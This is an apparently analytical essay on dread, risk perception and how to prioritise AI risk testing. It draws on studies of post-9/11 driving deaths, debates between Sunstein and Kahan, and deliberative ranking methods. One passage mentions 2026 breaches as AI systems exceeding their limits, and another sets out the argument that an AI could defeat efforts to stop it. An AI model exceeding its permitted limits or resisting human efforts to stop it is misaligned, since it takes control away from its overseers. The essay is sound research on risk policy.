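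These studies give good evidence that the cost of saving a life varies enormously, but much weaker evidence that fear is the reason. A rule can also be expensive for each life it saves because the science was poor or because a company lobbied for it. The best-documented case of public spending driven by fear is still the Superfund law, which followed the alarm over Love Canal.

### Road deaths after September 11

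The best-known estimate of lives lost to dread is from Gigerenzer's *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire* (2006), which estimated that about 1,595 Americans died on the roads in the year after the September 11, 2001 attacks because people drove instead of flying. That is six times the 256 passengers who died on the four hijacked planes.

If fear moved people from planes to cars after the September 11 attacks, flying should have fallen, and driving and fatal crashes should have risen. Passenger miles on American airlines were 20% lower in October 2001 than a year earlier. In the 12 months after the attacks, driving rose by about 3% over the previous year, compared with 0.9% in the eight months before them. On rural interstate highways, which people use for long trips, it rose by 5.2% in the last three months of 2001. Both increases faded after a year.

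Gigerenzer then compared the number of fatal crashes in each month with the average for 1996 to 2000. He subtracted nine crashes a month, because crashes in 2001 had already been slightly above that average before the attacks. This left 1,505 extra crashes between October 2001 and September 2002. Each fatal crash killed 1.06 people on average, which gives 1,595 extra deaths.

The increase in driving is the weakest step in Gigerenzer's argument. Su, Tran and colleagues, in *Driving under the influence (of stress)*, reanalyzed his earlier estimate, which covered only the last three months of 2001, and found no significant national rise in driving or traffic deaths. *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents* (Ayton, Murray and Hampton, 2019) explains that Americans had driven about 2.9% more each year since 1970, so the rise after the attacks was normal. Su and colleagues did find more deaths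 in the Northeast, which they attributed to stress. Driving had not increased significantly there, but citations for driving under the influence of alcohol or drugs had. Another critic, in a comment on *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents*, asked whether Gigerenzer had committed the ecological fallacy of drawing conclusions about individuals from group totals. National figures cannot show that the people who died would otherwise have flown.

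Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer replied in 2012 with data for each state. Driving in the last months of 2001 rose by 27.2 miles per inhabitant per month, compared with an average of 9.9 in the five previous years. It rose most in states where people had more highways and cars. Deaths rose with driving rather than with closeness to New York, which counts against stress as the main cause. *Driving fatalities after 9/11* (Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon, 2009) also found an effect after controlling for weather, road conditions and long-term trends, and put it at 327 deaths a month in late 2001 and perhaps 2,300 in all. The switch to driving probably killed many people, but the figure of 1,595 is much less certain than it looks.

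Driving instead of flying in the autumn of 2001 was probably a mistake, even given what people knew at the time. Gigerenzer cites an estimate that driving 12 miles is about as dangerous as taking one nonstop flight. A 600-mile drive therefore carried about 50 times the risk of a flight, and was safer only if flying had become more than 50 times as dangerous. Nobody could rule out further hijackings, but that would have been a very large increase in risk.

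Other attacks had different effects. After bombs on commuter trains killed 191 people in Madrid in 2004, Spaniards took fewer trains for two months. López-Rousseau found in *Avoiding the Death Risk of Avoiding a Dread Risk* that they did not drive more and that there were no extra road deaths. After the London bombings of 2005, Ayton and colleagues found 7.1% fewer Underground journeys and 10.6% more bicycle journeys than expected. They estimated that 214 more cyclists than expected were injured or killed in the second half of that year, and found no increase in car casualties.

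The harm done by dread thus depends on what people do instead. In AI assessment, the equivalent of driving instead of flying is neglecting one danger because staff and money have gone to a more frightening one. Moving a virologist from testing for bioweapons risk to detecting fake invoices may achieve little, because the virologist won't be much use there, but money and computing power are easier to move.

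### Is the evidence for the feared AI scenarios too thin?

Some critics say that the most dreaded AI scenarios get more attention than they deserve. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, challenged two widely read publications from the same year, which argued that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. El Louadi questioned each of the argument's three steps: that AI systems will rapidly improve themselves, that they will become far more intelligent than people, and that they will have aims that are lethal to us.

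Later events have weakened part of this criticism. In 2023, a *Washington Post* article called extinction from AI "a purely hypothetical risk". Since the Hugging Face and Medicare breaches of 2026, that description no longer reasonably applies to AI systems exceeding their limits. But the argument that AI could cause extinction also requires that an AI system could defeat everybody's efforts to stop it, which the breaches do not establish.

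Critics can still fairly say that AI-assisted pandemics have no track record, but the absence of a disaster is very little evidence about how likely a rare event is. Three years without one would have a probability of 97% if the yearly chance were 1 in 100, and 99.7% if it were 1 in 1,000, so three quiet years barely help us judge which figure is closer to the truth.

Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, argued that demands for strong evidence get the burden of proof wrong. The more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price's example was the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals. NASA's management put the risk of catastrophic failure at 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put it at about 1 in 100. For AI that could kill everyone, Price suggested a very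 rough upper limit on the risk of 1 in 10 million, which is about the rate of serious accidents per commercial flight and would still mean 800 expected deaths.

One objection to the rule is that anybody could demand attention by describing a big enough disaster. Price replied that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny, and the 5% median from the survey of AI researchers supports him. But these probabilities are opinions rather than measurements, and some come from the specialists whose judgment is in dispute. The rule is most convincing as a reason to keep investigating a danger. It does not settle how much effort the danger should get, because a planner who takes five dangers seriously still has to divide one budget among them.

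Sunstein made an exception to his argument for cases like this. When nobody can assign probabilities, he thought it reasonable to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. That would excuse much of what otherwise looks like probability neglect. But this rule doesn't help much in ranking AI dangers, because several of them could kill millions of people in the worst case. We also aren't completely ignorant of how likely they are, and Sunstein noted that even a wide range of probabilities can constrain an analysis.

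Dread can also be a fair guide if dangers differ more in how much harm they could do than in how likely they are. A danger that could kill a million people has greater expected harm than one that could kill a thousand, unless it is at least 1,000 times less likely. Among the 18 risks to which the Delphi panel gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, the highest chance was 21.5%, so the probabilities differed by little more than a factor of two. If the panel was right, ranking those 18 by severity alone would be roughly right. But the panel counted $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe. It did not estimate the chance of a billion deaths, and that chance could differ between risks by a factor of thousands.

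### Do warnings of extinction distract from everyday harms?

In 2023 *Nature*'s editors told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". They suggested that such talk helped technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords also warned that exaggerated fears about threats to human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate dangers. The article itself argues that wealthy countries' concern with extinction can hide harms that people in poorer countries already suffer.

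The distinction between immediate and speculative dangers is harder to defend now. The Lords listed cyberattacks among the immediate dangers, but OpenAI now also tracks them as a severe risk, and the EU's code lists them as one. Fraud and discrimination fit the critics' claim better than mental health does, because their victims are harder to picture.

Critics who say that talk of extinction distracts from present harms have to show that it caused the neglect of those harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) disputes the claim step by step. Investment in AI rose along with talk of extinction, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both. Companies also worry about immediate harms that could damage their brands. The paper accepts that some distraction is possible when people talk only about future systems and explicitly play down present harms.

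Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such narratives distract the public. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five news headlines and opening lines about existential risk. Others read about immediate harms such as bias, or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they differed in content but not in tone. Participants then rated which outcomes AI could cause, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

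The table shows how reading about existential risk changed these ratings. "Significant" means the change was still statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28, significant | – | +0.25, significant |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18, significant | – | +0.12 |
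| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people more worried about existential harm without consistently making them less worried about anything else. Only the fall of 0.42 in Study 2 supports the distraction hypothesis, and it narrowly missed significance (adjusted p = 0.051) and did not recur in the larger Study 3. All groups in Study 3 thought AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

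*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a blog post about the experiments, goes too far in concluding that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". Participants read five headlines and answered straight away, so the experiments cannot show what years of such coverage would do. They also rated each kind of harm separately, so they could be worried about everything, while a planner has to choose. In the first two studies, participants also ranked harms against one another, which would be a better test, but the paper concentrates on the separate ratings. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said more cautiously that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present ones.

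*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments on public concern leave open whether existential narratives affect funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. A legislature has limited time and a safety team has a limited payroll, so these narratives could distract institutions even if they don't distract the public. But a donor who funds pandemic prevention might otherwise have given nothing to AI safety, in which case the donation took no money away from work on fraud.

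Critics could prove their case with budgets that showed work on fraud or discrimination shrinking as work on bioweapons grew, but companies keep those budgets private. The closest example is OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its framework, and there is no sign that the staff moved to biology. For now, it is reasonable to believe that fear of extinction has not made the public indifferent to everyday harms, and to remain undecided about whether it has taken resources from efforts to address those harms.

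### Where should the next month of testing go?

Even a perfect ranking by expected harm would not be enough for a planner to decide what to test next. In an invented example, a company has ten months of staff time to spend on two risk domains.

| | Domain X | Domain Y |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | 100 | 50 |
| Share of harm that ten more months of testing would avert | 2% | 8% |
| Harm averted | 2 | 4 |

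X is twice as dangerous as Y, but the ten months do twice as much good in Y. This could happen if X is a dreaded domain where a large team has already found the obvious problems, and Y is a dull one that nobody has examined. Following dread would then lead to a worse decision, even though the more dreaded domain is also the more dangerous one. A second ten months should still go to X if they would avert 2 units there and only another 1.5 in Y.

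Testing averts harm only when somebody acts on the result. The 2% for X could mean that the tests have a 4% chance of finding a problem and that fixing it would remove half the harm. If the company would add the same safeguards whatever the tests found, the tests would avert no harm, however frightening the domain. Asking whether the results would change the safeguards is a useful check on work that exists mainly to reassure people.

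A defender of dread can reply that nobody knows these numbers for a new danger. If X's expected harm were 300 instead of 100, ten months spent on it would avert 6 units and X would come first. Estimates for AI-assisted pandemics are uncertain by far more than a factor of three, and the percentages are guesses too. The planner should therefore work out how much each estimate would have to change to reverse the decision, rather than trust the difference between 2 and 4.

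That uncertainty can be a reason to test the dreaded domain, because testing may be the only way to learn how likely the harm is. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that X's expected harm of 100 combines a 90% chance that the true figure is 10 with a 10% chance that it is 910. Suppose also that a test could tell which figure is true, and that the company would respond to the higher one with safeguards that halved the harm. The test would then avert 0.1 × 455, or about 45 units, far more than the 4 available in Y. This advantage disappears if the test cannot distinguish the two cases. Testing a model can show whether it gives useful help to someone making a pathogen, but not how many people want to make one.

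## Which parts of dread are values that a ranking should respect?

Some of what people dread about a hazard would still trouble them if they knew exactly how likely and how deadly it was. Slovic argued in his 1987 paper that lay people's conception of risk is "much richer" than the experts' and reflects legitimate concerns that expert assessments usually leave out. Sunstein reviewed Slovic's work in *The Laws of Fear* (2001) and concluded that people make many mistakes when they think about risk. Both can be right, since people who consider more aspects of a risk can bring in legitimate values and also make more errors.

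One way to separate the values in dread from the factual mistakes is to imagine two dangers that everyone knows are equally likely and would kill the same number of people. The first threatens workers who agreed to it in return for higher pay, and the second threatens neighbors whom nobody asked. Someone who still thinks the second is worse is not making a mistake about the numbers, but someone who thought so only because they had overestimated the deaths should now change their mind.

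### Consent and fairness

The philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette defended lay concerns about consent and fairness in her 1991 book *Risk and Rationality*. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Whether it is acceptable to impose a risk depends on who bears it, who benefits and whether the people exposed agreed to it, as well as on how many it is likely to kill.
2. An estimate of expected deaths contains none of this information.
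3. Experts at estimating deaths have no special authority on consent or fairness.
4. People can therefore reasonably reject a risk that is smaller than others they accept.

Medicine already works this way. A surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, even if the operation would almost certainly help. Sunstein's critics think he overlooks the third premise. *Risk and Reason*, a critical review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of one of his books, says he treats any evaluation of risk as politics rather than reason unless it comes from cost-benefit experts.

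The main difficulty is that nobody can get everyone's consent. Anyone who drives to a shop imposes a tiny risk on every pedestrian along the way, and if each pedestrian had a veto, nobody could drive. The argument is more plausible if a lack of consent creates a duty to justify the risk, compensate the people exposed or give them a say through an elected body. That makes consent relevant to a ranking, but doesn't determine how much weight it should get.

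A company should want better evidence of safety before it exposes people who never agreed to a risk than before it exposes informed volunteers. Getting that evidence takes testing, so the lack of consent is a reason to put more effort into assessment as well as safeguards, even though testing a model cannot obtain that consent.

### Can an emotion tell us anything?

Sabine Roeser, a Dutch philosopher of technology, argues more broadly that whether a risk is acceptable is a moral question, and that people gain moral knowledge partly through emotions such as sympathy and indignation. An analyst who sets emotion aside therefore loses some of the knowledge needed to answer the question. *Emotions and risk regulation* similarly objects that the standard idea of risk leaves out the essential role of emotion.

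Roeser accepts that fear and disgust sometimes mislead people. She thinks people should check their emotions against the facts and against other emotions. For example, an engineer who is enthusiastic about a new plant could try to feel sympathy for the people who would live beside it. Her second premise is the most disputable, because a person can work out that an arrangement is unfair without feeling anything. But emotion often makes people notice the unfairness. An analyst can therefore treat dread as a prompt to look for a moral reason, and give the dread no moral weight if there doesn't seem to be one.

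The legal scholar Dan Kahan, in *Two Conceptions of Emotion in Risk Regulation*, distinguishes two views of what emotion does. On the first, people lack the time or ability to weigh risks and benefits, so they rely on gut reactions and make predictable errors. On the second, people use emotion to judge which attitude to a danger fits their values. Kahan bases his case for respecting emotion on the second view. He argues that a society expresses its values when it tolerates or bans a risk, and that citizens care about the values expressed, which they perceive through emotion, as well as the consequences. Experts know more about the size of risks, but they have no special insight into which values the law should express.

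Nuclear waste is one of Kahan's examples. Some people object to leaving later generations a growing stock of toxic material. An analyst might reply that those generations will probably find a way to deal with it, and include that probability in the calculation. This doesn't answer people who think it is wrong to leave later generations the problem at all.

If emotion fills in for missing knowledge, it should influence people's opinions of a technology less as they learn more about it, whereas if it expresses values, its influence should grow, because people have to know something about a technology before they can tell whether it fits their values. Kahan and four colleagues tested this with nanotechnology. About 80% of their participants had heard little or nothing about it, yet nearly 90% had an opinion on whether its risks would outweigh its benefits. Feelings influenced opinions more among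 people who already knew something about nanotechnology and among those who received information before giving their views.

Kahan calls this result far from conclusive. Another explanation is that people who know more may be better at finding support for what they already feel. Kahan and other colleagues found signs of this in a 2017 experiment, in which participants interpreted a table of results from an invented study. When the table was about a skin cream, people who were good with numbers read it correctly more often. When it was about gun control, skill with numbers helped mainly when the correct answer favored the participant's political side. So a feeling isn't necessarily a value just because the person who has it is well informed.

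Asking people what they would want if the facts were different reveals more. Kahan cites a survey in which 87% of opponents of stricter gun control agreed that it would be wrong to stop law-abiding citizens from owning guns for self-protection even if gun control greatly reduced crime. By their own account, their position does not depend on the crime figures. Pollsters could ask people who want a particular AI system banned whether they would still want the ban if the system proved safe.

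### Values or blunders?

In *Fear of Democracy*, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005) used this account to criticize Sunstein, who had proposed that politically insulated experts use cost-benefit analysis to correct for irrational public fears. They argued that many of the fears he called irrational express cultural values. Egalitarians, for instance, tend to worry about pollution and industrial technology, partly because they object to the inequality that commerce produces. Individualists tend to dismiss those dangers and worry that gun control will leave them defenseless. According to Kahan and colleagues, expert analysis removes factual errors but also "systematically detaches law from popular understandings of the ideal society". The *Harvard Law Review* published their essay in 2006 with Sunstein's reply.

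Sunstein (2006), in *Misfearing*, answered that culture is one way people come to make mistakes. People have limited time and information, so they pick up beliefs from others. Someone who thinks a pesticide kills 10,000 people a year when it kills ten is wrong, even if all their friends agree. He argued that democratic governments should respond to people's values but not to their blunders.

In their rejoinder, *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, Kahan and Slovic (2006) maintained that a commitment to democracy forbids simply dismissing popular views of risk as products of limited rationality. But they admitted they were ambivalent about when beliefs formed in this way deserve respect, and said they had overstated their position if they seemed to want governments to respect every such belief, however mistaken.

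Sunstein is right about factual beliefs, because the number of people a pathogen would kill does not depend on anyone's values. Kahan and colleagues are right that correcting factual errors does not leave the decision to experts. Suppose a town's residents want to close a chemical plant because they believe it kills 50 people a year, when it actually kills one. Once they know this, they may drop the demand, or they may still object because the fumes settle on the town's poorest street. A cost-benefit analysis that counts only the one death cannot show which they would do, so somebody has to ask them.

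Some sincere values should still carry no weight. Kahan describes patients who calmly accept the ordinary risks of surgery but fear the much smaller risk of catching HIV from the surgeon. Their fear may express contempt for groups they associate with AIDS. In *The Secret Ambition of Cass Sunstein*, a blog post about the dispute, Kahan (2005) acknowledges that it may be wrong to follow public perceptions completely, because some of them are unjust. He suggests that this could be a reason to defend cost-benefit analysis, whose dull economic language may keep cultural conflict out of the law.

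### Blame and shame

In *Risk, Fear, Blame, Shame and the Regulation of Public Safety*, the philosopher Jonathan Wolff examines why Britain spends so much on preventing train crashes. A system to stop trains from running red lights would have cost at least £3.6 billion, or nearly £100 million for each passenger's life saved, about 100 times the official value of preventing a death. About 3,500 people a year were dying on Britain's roads at the time, where the same money could have saved far more lives.

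Part of the demand for safer trains came from a factual error. When researchers asked about 1,000 people how many passengers die in rail accidents each year, the average answer, excluding extreme guesses, was 99, while the true figure was about six. But Wolff argues that the spending is irrational only if the sole purpose of safety policy is to save as many lives as possible, and people may reasonably have other purposes.

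One such value is preventing deaths for which somebody is to blame. A rodent gnawing through a wire, a careless electrician or an arsonist can cause a fatal house fire. The victim's death is equally terrible in each case, yet many people would give priority to stopping the arsonist. Wolff therefore thinks analysts should record the cause of a hazard separately from its probability and the harm it does. He distinguishes malice from recklessness (knowing about a risk and not taking proper account of it) and negligence (failing to consider a risk that one could have foreseen).

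Another purpose is to avoid shame. After a train crash, people may be embarrassed that their country still relies on a driver noticing a light. Companies have a similar motive, which Wolff calls "not on my watch". They know that accidents will happen somewhere but don't want to be responsible for them.

Wolff described what influences people's attitudes but did not settle which of these influences policy should follow. Policy has more reason to follow blame than embarrassment, because deliberately killing someone is a wrong in addition to the death. A company's embarrassment gives the company a reason to act, but doesn't give anyone else a reason to think the danger is more serious.

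### Counting fear itself

A ranking can also count fear as a harm in its own right. Someone who lies awake worrying about a danger suffers even if the danger is imaginary. Adler (2004), in *Fear Assessment*, proposed that regulators count fear the way they count minor illnesses such as headaches and coughs. They would predict how many days of fear a regulation would prevent and multiply that number by a standard price per day, based on interviews about what people would pay to avoid a day of fear.

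For example, suppose that ten million people each spend five days a year afraid of a danger, and that a day of fear costs $10. The fear then costs $500 million a year, equivalent to about 38 deaths if preventing a death is worth $13 million. If the danger also causes 100 expected deaths a year, the fear adds 38% to its harm. If the danger is very unlikely to kill anyone, the fear could be most of the harm.

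One objection is that paying to reduce fear rewards those who spread it. A campaign that doubled the days of fear would double this part of the estimate, so companies that sell security and groups raising money for a cause would have a reason to frighten people. Officials can gain too. Zeckhauser and Sunstein describe an "action bias" toward acting on unlikely dangers, which is especially strong when officials can get credit for responding.

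A planner can meet part of this objection by counting the fear but choosing the cheapest way to reduce it. Giving people accurate information ought to be cheaper than a new safety program, though Wolff warns that information campaigns are expensive and rarely more than slightly effective. Talking about a danger can also increase the fear. Kahan quotes Sunstein's advice that the best way to calm fear of an unlikely danger may be to change the subject. More testing is a sensible response to fear only if the results would reassure people or lead to better safeguards, and alarming results could add to the fear.

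### The characteristics one at a time

A high score for dread or unknown risk can combine moral reasons, evidence about the probability or size of a harm, and ignorance that research could reduce. The table covers eight characteristics separately, and "evidence" there means evidence about probability or size.

| Characteristic | Moral reason? | Evidence? | Reason to investigate? |
|---|---|---|---|
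| Involuntary exposure | Yes | Weak | Yes, before exposing people |
| Unfair distribution | Yes | No | Yes, to find out who is harmed |
| Threat to future generations | Yes | Yes, about size | Yes, if the harm may last |
| Lack of control | Mostly through consent | Yes, if nobody can stop the harm | Yes, to test safeguards |
| Catastrophic potential | Not by itself | Yes, about size | Yes, if the size is uncertain |
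| Newness | No | Weak | Yes |
| Scientific ignorance | Only through consent | No | Yes, if research can reduce it |
| Vividness | No | No | No |

*Involuntary exposure* matters morally for the reasons Shrader-Frechette gave. It is weak evidence of how likely or large the harm is, although people who choose a risk can often avoid it or stop taking it.

A death total does not show *unfair distribution*. A danger that kills 100 people spread evenly across the population has the same total as one that kills 100 people in a single poor district. To account for this difference, an analyst has to find out who would die, which may require separate tests for different languages, age groups or countries.

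*A threat to future generations* is partly a matter of how much harm is done. If the estimate of harm already includes people not yet born, giving them extra weight would count them twice. If it covers only people alive today, the analyst should extend it. People may still object to leaving later generations a problem to solve, regardless of how many people it would kill.

*Lack of control* can mean that the person at risk can't control the hazard, or that nobody can. A lack of personal control is poor evidence of danger, since an airline passenger has less control than a driver but flying is safer than driving. Knowing that nobody could stop the harm once it began is much more informative, because the harm would probably be larger. The moral objection is mostly that someone else decides what risks a person will face, which is again a matter of consent.

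*Catastrophic potential* belongs in the estimate of a danger's size, and the studies of large accidents gave little support for giving it extra weight. Even Sunstein allows special precautions against catastrophes. According to a critical review in the magazine America, his book proposes an "anti-catastrophe principle" that would limit regulatory precaution to potentially catastrophic pollution.

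Investigating a *new* technology is likely to teach us more than investigating a familiar one, because the new one has a shorter record. But being new is not morally wrong in itself, and many new things turn out to be harmless.

*Scientific ignorance* makes a risk estimate less certain, but not higher. It is a good reason for research only if research could reduce it. It also affects consent, because people cannot properly agree to a risk when nobody can tell them how large it is.

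*Vividness* should not count in the ranking. A vivid account may remind an analyst that an illness is long and painful, but that suffering belongs in the estimate of harm however the illness is described.

### Counting the same thing twice

Adding a bonus for every dreaded characteristic can badly distort a ranking by counting the same concern more than once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a planner expects an engineered pandemic to cause an average of 1,000 deaths a year. The estimate is this high because the disease would spread out of control and could kill millions. The planner then doubles the score for lack of control, again for catastrophic potential, and a third time because people say they dread pandemics. The score of 8,000 puts the pandemic above a danger expected to cause 5,000 deaths a year. All three bonuses may come from the same belief that an outbreak would be impossible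 to contain, which was already included in the original 1,000.

Double counting is easy because the ratings overlap. In the 2013 repeat of the original psychometric study, hazards that scored high for catastrophe usually scored high for dread and lack of control too. Before adding a bonus, the planner should ask what concern would remain if the estimate of deaths were correct. For the pandemic, the lack of consent and the wrong of deliberate killing would remain. Malice can also cause double counting. The estimate should include the extra harm done by an attacker who chooses the worst time and place, but not the wickedness of the act.

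### A pandemic and a confidant

An engineered pandemic that an AI system helped to cause would have almost every characteristic of dread risk. A chatbot that encourages a lonely user to harm themselves has few of them, since the user chose to confide in it, can stop the conversation and is the only person in immediate danger.

The estimate of expected harm already accounts for most of the pandemic's higher dread score. The remaining moral concerns are that its victims would not have agreed to the risk, that many of them would have gained nothing from the AI system, and that someone may have released the disease on purpose.

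These concerns apply to the chatbot more than its low dread score suggests. The user agreed to a conversation but not to a risk of self-harm, and the company probably knows far more than the user about how often its chatbot fails. A child or a person in crisis can hardly give informed consent. The harm also falls mostly on people who are already ill or isolated, while the company and its other users get most of the benefit. By Wolff's definitions, a developer is negligent if it could have foreseen this harm but never considered it, and reckless if it knows of such cases and carries on without taking proper account of them.

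The share of chatbot users who gave informed consent can decide the order of the ranking. Suppose that the pandemic causes 100 expected deaths a year, all without consent, that the chatbots cause 200, and that the planner gives a death without consent w times the weight of a death with consent. If all the chatbot users had consented, the pandemic would score 100w and the chatbots 200, so the pandemic would rank first whenever w was more than 2. If only half had consented, the chatbots would score 100w + 100 and rank first however large w was.

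The pandemic could still rank first if its expected deaths were higher. It might also deserve more testing because its expected harm is more uncertain, whereas a company can learn much about its chatbot from past conversations.

### Public agencies and private developers

A public agency spends taxpayers' money and enforces rules that citizens cannot opt out of, so it owes them reasons and should give weight to their values, unless those values rest on factual mistakes or contempt for other people. A private developer has no public mandate to apply such values. If it decided to count a death from a bioweapon twice as much as a death from bad medical advice, voters could not reverse the decision.

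This suggests that an agency should defer more to public values than a company should, at least on how to weigh deaths against money or one kind of death against another. On consent and fairness, the company's duty is at least as strong as the agency's, because the company creates the risk and profits from it. It owes this duty to the people it exposes, even if the public is indifferent. Its customers' approval does not satisfy the duty either, since the victims of a pandemic may never have used the product.

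The public also has no single set of values to follow. In *Diverse Conceptions of Emotions in Risk Regulation*, a response to Kahan, Huang points out that people perceive risk differently depending on their age, gender, race and other identities. American liberals worry more than conservatives about AI ending humanity. Elections and legislatures give an agency a recognized way to settle such disagreements that a company lacks. But a national agency answers only to its own citizens, even though an engineered pandemic would cross borders.

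Kahan and colleagues wanted procedures that would make regulation responsive to the public while keeping it rational and respectful of different cultures. *Risk regulation* (2006), a blog post on their exchange with Sunstein, found their suggestions for institutions rather vague. Developers could make a modest start by publishing the value judgments in their risk thresholds and adopting a public body's judgment where one exists. California's legislature, for example, put an implied price on a death when it defined catastrophic risk. People who think that price is wrong can ask their representatives to change it, but they have no comparable way to change OpenAI's own definition of "severe harm".

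## How can a ranking use public concerns without copying public errors?

A ranking can use public concerns without copying public errors if specialists estimate how likely and how harmful each danger is, and members of the public study those estimates before judging how much each kind of harm matters. Researchers have tried this on school safety, pollution and terrorism, and it usually brings people's rankings closer together. It works less well for dangers whose probabilities nobody knows, which include several of the most feared AI dangers.

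Even a well-informed public would probably not rank dangers purely by expected harm. Friedman (2014) asked 3,000 people to compare pairs of risks from a list of 100 that can kill. Their priorities mainly reflected judgments about which victims deserve more protection and when the government should step in, rather than mistakes about the size of the risks. If that is right, better risk estimates will change only some of the public's priorities.

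Officials may also ignore a ranking that leaves out public concerns. Lathrop (1981), in *Evaluating Technological Risk*, describes a plan to build a liquefied natural gas terminal at Oxnard, California. A consulting firm found the site very safe, though it said that an extremely unlikely accident could kill up to 70,000 people. Because of that possibility, politicians required a site away from any city, and the company had to change its plans. Such cases could equally well mean that the analysts measured too little or that something is wrong with the decision makers, which Lathrop notes is the conclusion analysts tend to draw.

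### Values inside the facts

The specialists' half of the work also involves value judgments. *Risk*, Fischhoff's guide for a committee of the US National Research Council, gives coal mining as an example. Over 30 years, accidental deaths per ton of coal fell by a lot while deaths per employee rose slightly, because each miner produced more coal. A government that needs a certain amount of coal may prefer the first measure, and a union leader may prefer the second. Counting lost years of life instead of deaths gives more weight to deaths among the young.

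AI companies face the same choice. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice half as often per conversation but people use it three times as much, the company can report a 50% improvement while the total harm rises by 50%. The public should have a say in which figure goes into the ranking.

The National Academies warn against assuming that public discussion comes only after analysis, since both can contribute at every step. For example, someone who has lost their savings to a voice-cloning scam may know about harms that an analyst did not think to count.

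### The Carnegie Mellon method

The best-tested procedure comes from Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. Florig, Morgan and colleagues (2001), in *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)*, describe how experts prepare the material and other people do the ranking. With the refinements of later studies, it works like this:

1. Experts define the risks and sort them into categories. Most exercises use between 6 and 14, because longer lists confuse people.
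2. They choose the attributes that will describe every risk, such as deaths in an average year, the most deaths in one event and how far people can control their exposure. Willis and colleagues explain that some of the attributes come from the psychometric studies of dread.
3. They write a summary sheet for each risk in a standard format, so that participants can compare like with like.
4. Each participant reads the sheets and ranks the risks by overall judgment. This is the *holistic* ranking.
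5. Each participant then ranks the attributes by importance, and the researchers calculate the order of risks that these priorities imply. Participants compare the two rankings and think about why they differ.
6. A group discusses the risks and ranks them together. Afterward each person ranks them once more alone, and may depart from the group's answer.

The fifth step does most to separate errors from values. Suppose someone ranks terrorism first but says that yearly deaths matter most, and the ranking calculated from their stated priorities puts influenza first. They may realize that they had overlooked the death tolls, and move terrorism down. Or they may decide that deliberate killing matters more to them than they had said, and change their priorities. The method does not determine which they should do, but it makes them notice the conflict.

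Florig and colleagues built a test case of 22 health and safety risks at an imaginary middle school. In *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (II)*, Morgan, DeKay and colleagues (2001) had 218 risk managers rank these risks, and the holistic and calculated rankings matched reasonably well. The managers also ranked the risks similarly even where they disagreed about which attributes mattered most. This is encouraging for ranking AI dangers, since people with different values may still agree on much of the order.

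### Do informed people agree more?

Participants usually agree more at the end of an exercise than at the start. The table gives the average correlation between two participants' rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Exercise | First ranking | Final ranking |
|---|---|---|
| School risks, risk managers | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Health and ecological risks in an imaginary county, lay people | 0.39 | 0.87 |
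| Homeland security, group 1 | 0.29 | 0.77 |
| Homeland security, group 2 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Homeland security, group 3 | 0.15 | 0.54 |

The rise in the second homeland security group was small enough to be due to chance. In the county exercise, Willis, DeKay and colleagues (2004, *Ecological Risk Ranking*) had 23 lay people rank ten hazards described by 20 attributes. The researchers suggest that the materials and discussion may have helped participants correct misconceptions and clarify their values.

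People might also converge because they give in to the group. In the homeland security exercise, the group's ranking predicted a person's final ranking more strongly than that person's own first ranking did (coefficients of 0.66 and 0.36). Participants rated their groups 5.2 on a scale from 0 to 6 for encouraging different opinions, but people who have conformed don't always know it. Their rankings tracked the facts on the sheets at least as well at the end as at the beginning, which is better evidence of learning.

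Other studies disagree about how much the information matters. *Examining the Effectiveness of Risk Elicitations* (2019) compared the deliberative method with an ordinary national survey on homeland security, and reports that the deliberative method produced better-informed rankings with fewer signs of bias. But Siegrist, Hübner and Hartmann (2018), in *Risk Prioritization in the Food Domain Using Deliberative and Survey Methods*, found almost the opposite with 28 hazards from food and everyday items. Lay people who received detailed descriptions ranked the hazards much like those who did not, and discussion changed little. Lay people and experts still differed significantly on 18 of the 28 hazards.

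Asking people to compare risks side by side may help as much as describing the risks to them. According to *Engaging with comparative risk appraisals*, 2,065 people judged 12 environmental risks differently from experts when they considered them one at a time, but ranked them much as experts did when they considered all 12 together. Most polls about AI ask about one danger at a time.

Agreement with experts isn't necessarily the right goal. Siegrist and colleagues found that trust was an important predictor of lay rankings, and a person can reasonably rank a danger higher because they distrust whoever manages it. A planner would want to know whether that distrust is deserved before using the ranking.

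### Ten threats to the United States

The homeland security exercise is the closest to ranking AI dangers, because it mixed familiar dangers with attacks that have never happened. To supply the facts, *Assessing Homeland Security Risks* (Lundberg and Willis, 2015) estimated the yearly risk from ten hazards using public sources. Lundberg and Willis used more than 400 reports to prepare a four-page sheet on each hazard, covering 17 attributes. In the fall of 2012, 26 members of the public in Pittsburgh and Santa Monica were each paid $100 to spend five or six hours ranking the hazards.

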